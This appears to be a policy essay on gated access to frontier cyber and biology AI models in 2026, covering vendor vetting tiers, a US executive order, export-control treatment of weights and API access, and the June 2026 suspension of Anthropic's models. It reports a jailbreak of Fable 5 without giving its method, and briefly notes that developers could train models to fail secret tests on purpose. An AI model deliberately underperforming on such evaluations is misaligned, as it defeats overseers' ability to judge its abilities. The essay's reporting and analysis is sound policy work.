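Even after vetting customers, providers can't easily avoid monitoring them closely, because thieves can take over their accounts. Anthropic can close a stolen account, but only after someone notices the theft. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI when a user makes a risky request.

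Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove an organisation for serving outside customers without approval. If an organisation exceeds its cap on users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI forbids testing systems without their owners' permission and reselling access.

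Neither company's rules describe an appeal to anyone outside the company. An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, which probably solves most problems of missing paperwork. Reapplying doesn't help an applicant whom Anthropic has misjudged, since the same company will read the same evidence.

### Biology

Both companies also restrict life-sciences models. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, and Anthropic's public Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes work with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models instead. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites researchers to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

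A few months' early access gives much less protection in biology than in software, because a company can fix a software flaw on millions of machines within weeks, while nobody can fix human vulnerability to a virus that quickly. The main reason to admit biologists is the value of their research, and that reason doesn't weaken when a rival model appears. Checks on biologists should also cover different things, such as laboratory safety and what a project could reveal, because a background check would not have caught the grant application on orthopoxviruses described earlier.

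### What the head start has achieved

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws first.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown.

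Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic itself calls checking, reporting and patching the bottleneck. If defenders had four months before criminals got a similar model, they would have had to handle nearly 600 flaws a week to get through 10,000. Each repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, as shown by the test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs into attacks.

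None of these counts shows how many of the flaws criminals already knew or would have found later, or whether break-ins became rarer. If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws in a program and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of the ten works. That chance is lower if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, and higher if they tend to find different ones.

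After Mozilla made 271 fixes to Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws. Some may be in code Mozilla has written since the spring. But the result suggests that early access to one model doesn't secure a program against the next, and that defenders will need it again with every large improvement.

A fairer test would compare similar programs whose maintainers got access on different dates, and count later attacks on each. Anthropic admitted partners at different times, so this test would be possible if it published the dates.

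### Companies as judges in their own market

Access has become valuable, so the power to grant it has too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. For example, a testing firm with access to Mythos can offer clients something a rival without it can't.

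The companies also compete with some applicants. Anthropic sells a code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. It also decides which other firms may build products on the model, and it isn't yet taking applications for products whose users can prompt the model directly. That rule has a good safety reason, since such products would give unvetted people access to Mythos. But it also protects Claude Security from some competition, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced the decision. OpenAI sells security tools too, so both companies have a financial interest in whom they admit. Gartner, a market research firm, expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to total $51.3 billion in 2026.

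The other difficulty is scale. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the government a part in deciding who is admitted to the higher tiers. Officials had 60 days to prepare two things.

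The first was a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models are powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term any further. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

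The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order doesn't list criteria for choosing them, though one stated purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure.

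An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases. The cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks, because the draft counted back from public release, while the final order counts back from release to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait longer than under the draft.

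If a model is four months ahead of open models, a full 30-day review can also use up a quarter of defenders' time. The review is worthwhile only if, during that month, agencies find something the partners would have missed or use the model to repair their own systems.

The order's section on frontier models says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore can't base a licensing requirement on this section, but another clause preserves their existing powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the government used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

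### From a request to an unpublished framework

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, then launched it broadly in July, before the framework was due on 1 August. The government therefore influenced who could use a major model before it had finished writing the procedure for doing so.

The White House showed companies the framework in August, but the public still couldn't read it in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign government that wants to test an American model before its hospitals use it would need to know whether the framework allows such sharing.

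In October the government's role expanded to include helping review individual customers for Specialized Access. Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new review for the models they already use, while newcomers go through the full process. This avoids interrupting useful work, but an organisation that Anthropic picked in April keeps an advantage over an equally qualified one that applied in October.

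### Is this a licence in all but name?

A developer can lawfully ignore the framework, so it isn't a licence in the sense of a permission without which an activity is illegal. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, warns that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. A note from another law firm, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the review windows and partner tier could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. After the 12 June suspension, every developer also knew that the government could halt a release by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider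 how the suspension affects industry's compliance.

The legal objection is that if the framework binds companies in practice, the executive branch has created a licence without a statute, and without the publication and public comment that US agencies must normally allow before making binding rules. The government's answer is that the companies agreed. To rebut that, a challenger would need evidence of pressure, and the companies that hold such evidence depend on the government's goodwill. A hospital or security firm left off the partner list is in an even weaker position, because the order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

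Critics also say the arrangement favours incumbents. Levi and colleagues advise developers to plan for security clearances and for staff who can handle classified tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic can afford both more easily than a new company can. This objection seems weaker for developers than for users. A company rich enough to train a model above the threshold can probably pay for some clearances, and the framework exempts open models. A two-person testing firm that loses its clients to a competitor with access to Mythos doesn't have comparable funds.

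Choosing the NSA raises a separate problem because, as Ropes & Gray note, it puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products. The NSA has the expertise, but it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it will sometimes learn of a flaw that it would rather use than report. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

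Some people think the arrangement is too weak because a developer can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The government's best argument is speed. OpenAI alone released cyber models in April, June, August and November 2026. A rule that took a year to write would have described models that nobody used any more. An informal request can also be lifted within weeks, as it was for GPT-5.6, whereas a statute tends to stay in force after the reasons for it have gone.

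The case for secrecy covers only the test questions. If the government published them, developers could train models to fail them on purpose, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. Those risks don't justify hiding who decides, how long a decision may take, which considerations count or how a company can object. Exam boards keep their questions secret but publish their rules, and the NSA could do the same.

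### A statute, or tiers run by a regulator

The Congressional Research Service says Congress can keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release. One House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act outlines security testing for frontier models. A statute of this kind would put the framework on firmer legal ground and cover developers that now decline to take part. But testing only determines whether a model is dangerous, so someone would still have to decide which customers may have access to it.

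Toh and Jain's regulator-run tiers would take that second decision away from companies as well. The regulator would have no competing product to protect. It could also accept one check for all providers, so a small firm wouldn't have to prove its identity separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But one mistaken refusal would then shut the firm out of every provider, whereas today it can try another.

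Speed would be the regulator's main difficulty. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Suppose an examiner can settle five applications a day, or about 1,250 a year. With 200,000 applicants, a low reading of Anthropic's "hundreds of thousands", the regulator would need 160 examiners to finish in a year. A national government could afford that, but applicants at the back of the queue would wait a year, by which time open models would probably have the same abilities.

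Dividing the work would avoid most of these problems. The law could set the criteria and deadlines, companies could continue to make the first decision, and a regulator could hear appeals and inspect a sample of refusals. If 2% of those 200,000 applicants appealed, eight examiners could handle the 4,000 cases in about a year, spending half a day on each. For the few users who want to test power grids or interbank transfers, the government has a better claim to decide directly, because a mistake could harm people who are customers of neither the company nor the applicant.

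### What a fair decision needs

The 2026 programmes have shown that companies can check thousands of pages of evidence about strangers when they want to sell them something. They have been less careful about what they owe the people they refuse. Whoever makes the decision, it should come with:

- published criteria, specific enough for applicants to judge their own chances before they apply, even if the test questions stay secret;
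- written reasons for a refusal or withdrawal, which may leave out intelligence sources but must tell the applicant what it could change;
- an appeal, within days for a withdrawal that interrupts defensive work, to someone who neither made the first decision nor sells a competing product;
- an expiry date, both for each user's access and for the restriction itself, which should lapse once the public can get an equivalent model elsewhere unless the authority gives fresh reasons to renew it.

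## How do export-control categories treat access to a model?

The US framework for restricted releases is voluntary, but export control is binding law. Officials have long used it to decide who may have a dangerous technology, depending on the item, country and customer. This works fairly well for model weights, because someone has to send the file, but badly for an API, because the provider sends the user only the model's answers.

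### How export law grades an item

Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

An exporter starts with the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which depends on technical properties. In the ECCN 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. A D instead of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. A chip falls into the top class of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

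The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Exporting an H100 requires one for China but generally not for Germany. The exporter also needs a licence if the German customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, or if the exporter knows that the buyer is building a missile. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of approval or of denial. A licence exception lets an exporter skip the application if it meets set conditions, such as getting the buyer to sign a promise about how it will use the item.

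Most ordinary goods have no specific code. They are still subject to the EAR, but usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, barred customers or forbidden uses.

### Why a model fits badly

Exporting an item means sending it out of the country, physically or electronically. Technology can also be exported through a release, which means letting a foreign person learn the technology by inspecting something or being told about it. A release inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country and is called a deemed export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the home country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If an engineer from China on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in California, the employer has exported the designs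 to China.

Deemed-export rules cover technology and source code but not a finished program, so it matters whether a weights file counts as technology or as software. The background section of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) calls AI models software programs, but the rule itself puts their weights in product group E, which covers technology.

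The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why "technology" is an awkward label for an AI model. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A drawing of a jet engine is technology for making the engine, but it isn't obvious what a chatbot is technology for. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word can't have meant AI models like these.

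An API user gets neither the weights nor the program. An answer could contain controlled technology, such as unpublished instructions for making a controlled component, and sending that answer abroad might then be an export, as emailing the same text would be. But this would control individual answers by their content rather than control access to the model. Much of what a model tells people is also already public, and so outside the EAR.

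### Three opinions on the cloud

BIS first dealt with remote use when a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet counted as exporting. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that it didn't, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask customers for their nationality, and it wasn't the exporter if a customer abroad exported the results.

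Under an exception in the opinion, an American needs a licence for any service that they know will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing. The company in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, so it would rarely have known. An AI provider can read requests and runs filters that look for weapons work. If a filter flags a customer and a reviewer agrees, the provider can hardly claim it did not know.

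According to Latham & Watkins's summary of a second opinion, from January 2011, a cloud provider isn't the exporter of its customers' data and so needs no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians on its staff who can see that data. Burns (2011), a lawyer who writes about export control, pointed out that the problem goes well beyond the cloud, since foreign administrators of ordinary internet servers could also read controlled data as it passes through.

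The opinion closest to the case of API access is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which considers foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, though it added that there might be an export of technology. It reached the same conclusion even for foreign governments using encryption software that they would have needed a licence to receive. DeButts (2014) took the opinion as assurance for companies that offer software only in the cloud. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the reasoning literalist. A foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would on a computer at home, apart from a slight lag.

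On this reasoning, an API call from abroad isn't an export of the model. But the opinions don't fit AI models perfectly, because BIS described users who send in their own data and get it back processed, whereas a model's answer contains information the user never had. Latham & Watkins stress that the opinions depend on their facts. BIS could probably treat AI differently without withdrawing the opinions, but it would have to explain why. All three were still on its website in June 2026, but the Commerce Department treated API access as a release in its letter to Anthropic that month, as Mayer Brown notes.

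### The Remote Access Security Act

Since 2022 the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could generally still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere and use them remotely. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill considered by Congress, would let BIS require licences for remote access as it does for exports.

The bill covers cases where a foreign person uses a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. It applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill restricts nothing by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules on which items, users and uses need a licence.

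The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it again on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

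The sponsors of the House bill were thinking of chips, and a companion bill in the Senate specifically mentions remote access for training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber operations. But the House text covers any item under US jurisdiction, and unpublished weights on a server in Virginia probably qualify. It is less clear whether someone who sends a prompt has "access" to the weights or only to a service that uses them. If Congress wants BIS to regulate API access, it could add a sentence saying so.

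Published weights would mostly be exempt from export controls, because published material isn't subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An American company that hosts an open model for foreign customers would still be giving them remote access to its chips, which are subject to the EAR, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict the hosting but not the model.

Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today, and Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the companion bill, said directly that it does. The bill and his statement are decent evidence of what Congress believes but weak evidence of what the existing statute means, since legislators sometimes restate a power that an agency already has.

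### ECCN 4E091, the code for weights

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, a code for the weights of advanced models. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights to any country.

BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model in the section on fine-tuning used about an eighth of that, and would have needed 83 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. BIS chose compute as a proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control models trained with less compute because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents.

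The code did not cover published weights, whatever their size. It also had a floating threshold, which I find the best idea in the rule. A closed model was covered only if its training compute reached both 10²⁶ operations and *F*, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. If open models improved until *F* was 4 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered, even if nobody amended the rule. This is close to an automatic expiry date based on foreign availability, the extent to which users can get an equivalent from suppliers outside the control.

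The weakness is that *F* is measured in compute. BIS itself observed that closed developers get more ability from the same compute because their methods are better. Suppose the best open model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations and a closed laboratory built a stronger one with 2 × 10²⁶. If officials calculated *F* from the open developer's methods, the stronger model would not be controlled. Distillation causes a similar problem, since a distilled copy can have much of the original's ability after far less training.

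Fine-tuning counted towards a closed model's total training compute. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would come under the code after another 10²⁵ of fine-tuning, unless an equally capable model had been published. The rule allowed someone who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private to use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training or a quarter of *F*, whichever was higher. With *F* at 4 × 10²⁶, the allowance would be 10²⁶. Like the EU's one-third test, this measures the size of a modification, so it misses small ones that strip out safeguards.

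BIS also applied the code to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Otherwise a developer could have avoided the licence by training in another country.

### Three groups of countries, but only two for weights

Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes three groups of destinations: 19 low-risk ones (including the United States), 25 embargoed ones, and a middle group of all the others. The middle group faced much looser restrictions on chips than on model weights.

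| Where the customer has its headquarters | Advanced chips | Weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| One of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, the UK or Taiwan | Mostly no licence | No licence, if the customer met security conditions |
| Most other countries, such as Brazil, India or Poland | Licence, normally granted up to a national quota | Licence, normally refused |
| An embargoed country, such as China | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

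For weights, a Polish company was in the same position as a Chinese one. BIS reasoned that a single leak would do permanent damage. That is a good argument for strict security but a weaker one for deciding by where a company is headquartered, since a careful bank in Warsaw may guard weights better than a careless start-up in Tokyo.

Under the rule, access depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it would keep the weights. A Japanese company could have kept them in a secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company would normally have been refused them even for an office in Tokyo. BIS was less strict about staff, and let permanent employees of companies from the listed countries work with the weights whatever their nationality. An American laboratory therefore wouldn't have needed a deemed-export licence for each foreign researcher.

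### One hospital, three kinds of access

A hospital in São Paulo, for example, might want to use an American model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations when no published model is as good. The table shows how the hospital's position would have differed under the code, and what has probably applied since BIS removed it.

| Kind of access | With 4E091 in force | Since its removal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the hospital the closed weights | Licence required, normally refused | No special code; only the general rules on embargoes, barred customers and forbidden uses, unless BIS notifies the developer that it needs a licence |
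| The hospital uses the model through an API | No new restriction | Not an export of the model under the 2014 opinion, though the June 2026 letter took another view |
| The developer publishes the weights and the hospital downloads them | Exempt | Outside the EAR |

BIS intended the difference between the first two rows. It wanted to control where weights and large groups of chips were located while leaving people free to use the models, and it called APIs a form of structured access. Under the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), API access from approved data centres abroad would become prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. This arrangement is sensible for a hospital that accepts a provider seeing its requests.

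The last row is harder to defend. If BIS refused a licence for the hospital, the developer could still lawfully publish the same file for anyone to download, including criminals, because the rule expressly protected intentional publication. BIS said it exempted open models because it knew of none above 10²⁶ operations, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and thought their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. Controlling a file that is already public would also be pointless. But none of this explains why the first publication of a frontier model should be easier than a supervised transfer to one hospital. The more likely explanation is legal, since the EAR have long exempted published information and a restriction on publishing could conflict with the First Amendment.

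### A code that nobody enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. Prominent American AI companies had complained that the rule obstructed their business without dealing with the security problem.

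The code then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty during that time about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, because some parts had written earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) into law. The formal end came on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. Nobody therefore knows how many licences companies would have sought, whether the security conditions would have prevented theft, or whether officials could have calculated *F* fast enough to be useful.

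### The 0Y521 holding category

If BIS wants to control models again, it can start with a temporary classification in the 0Y521 series, which covers items that seem to need control but have no suitable ECCN yet. The Y stands for the item type, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. An entry normally lasts a year, and BIS can extend it while it seeks agreement from other countries. In January 2020 BIS used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

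Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a 0Y521 entry, so that all developers would know what is controlled. This would be a clear improvement on an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item but leaves competitors unsure whether they need one too. The entry's time limit is also appropriate because open models catch up within months.

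A 0Y521 entry would have to describe the item, though, and compute no longer seems adequate for that. BIS could instead use a model's score on a test of cyber ability, but developers would need to know the test to classify their own models, so BIS could not keep it secret. A new code also would not turn API access into an export, because it would classify the model without changing how the 2014 opinion treats the question of whether a remote user receives anything.

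### The EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most EU members but not China, that agree on lists of dual-use items and weapons. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself. Members can follow the agreed text closely. For example, in the American rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, BIS deleted a definition of "adapted for use in war" from an entry on detection equipment because the members had agreed to drop the term.

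The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, takes much of its list from Wassenaar and uses the same style of code. National authorities issue most of the licences. Under the regulation, making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. "Making available" sounds broader than sending, and a regulator might argue that it covers a program that people outside the EU can run but not download. But an API user doesn't get the weights, so the argument is no easier to make than in the United States.

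Neither list appears to have an entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so the EU can intervene mainly through its catch-all rules. These cover unlisted items and some technical assistance when they are meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in embargoed countries. The rules could apply to a European provider that knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme through an API, but they don't set a general level of access for everyone else.

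Wassenaar also seems too slow to control AI models. Its members decide by consensus, usually once a year, and then need time to change their own laws. If open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, the public could have an equivalent open model before the members agree on how to describe the closed one.

### Which levers can the categories express?

The AI Diffusion Rule had provisions on each of the six parts of an access rule listed in the first section, but these often applied to chips or data centres rather than to the use of a model.

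| Lever | How well export categories express it | Example in the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Well, by country, headquarters and nationality | The list of 18 partners |
| Which operations | Well for holding weights, partly for fine-tuning, hardly at all for asking questions | In approved data centres, fine-tuning up to 25% of the original training compute |
| How much | Well for chips, not for use of a model | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country from 2025 to 2027 |
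| How fast | Only as a security condition | Limits on the output of any interface to the weights |
| From when | Indirectly | The floating threshold |
| Withdrawal | For future shipments, not for copies already sent | Loss of a data centre's approved status |

The chip quota came to about 50,000 H100s for each country. Officials can count chips because each one is a physical object with a known total processing performance (TPP). They could also count tokens, but only from the provider's usage records.

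The limit on speed resembles a rate limit, but it protects the weights from theft and does nothing to slow down a user who asks for malware. Operators of secure data centres had to prevent each interface to the weights from putting out data faster than its legitimate job required. If the weights could leak through an interface within six months, it had to be a narrow API designed to resist extraction. The weights of the 200-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, fill 400 gigabytes, so they would take longer than six months to leak only at less than about 25 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, that is some 6,000 tokens a second for all users together, which about 380 of the imaginary students from the first section would use up at full speed. Any large commercial service would exceed that rate and need the narrow API.

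Export law is therefore most precise about possession and has almost no terms for how intensively someone uses a model. Licence conditions could fill part of the gap. If the Remote Access Security Act passed and covered models, BIS could license API access for a foreign customer on condition that the provider capped usage at, say, 500 million tokens a month and kept the cyber filters on. The provider would then have to find out which of its users were foreign, which BIS told cloud companies in 2009 they didn't need to do.

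## What happened when the United States cut off access by nationality?

The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes on the evening of 12 June 2026 to identify these users, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had sued over the order. The company couldn't separate them from its American users, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days.

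### From launch to settlement

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had previously spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

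Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

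Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for any export of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A Brazilian engineer in California could therefore lawfully have used Fable 5 with a green card but not on a work visa. The rule also covered Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that barring foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

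On 26 June, after two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

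| User and model | 12–26 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| American member of the public, Fable 5 | Lawful, but switched off | Lawful, but switched off | Available |
| Foreign member of the public, Fable 5 | Licence required | Licence required | Available |
| Listed US organisation, Mythos 5 | Switched off | Allowed, including for foreign staff | Available |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence required for both models | Mythos 5 allowed, licence required for Fable 5 | Both allowed |

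The exemption fitted the models awkwardly, as the last row shows. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use the safer version, but not the version with fewer safeguards, of the same model.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. At that point, only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, although none of them still needed an export licence.

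Lutnick's final letter records Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane object that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives no right to a hearing or appeal. Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

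### Why the government acted, and why security experts objected

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave a fuller account. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly".

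Officials may also have worried about the vetted users. According to Semafor, the government was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, officials could have asked Anthropic to remove that partner without changing access to Fable 5.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessments.

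Anthropic called the reported jailbreak narrow. It tested several of its own older models, two OpenAI models, and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order withheld very little from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used one of the other models.

More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, made a similar argument in an open letter to Lutnick on 14 June. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they also thought limiting access put defenders at a disadvantage.

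These comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A patient attacker might have obtained more by building on the same method, so the government could reasonably have treated a small flaw as a warning of larger ones. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old ones, it is hard to see why the government couldn't wait a few days for a fix.

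Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing a model for each narrow one would halt nearly all releases. The company accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part in the June decision, but argues that the government needed to follow a proper procedure even if its technical case was sound.

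### Two legal grounds, each with a gap

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company, through an is-informed letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment.

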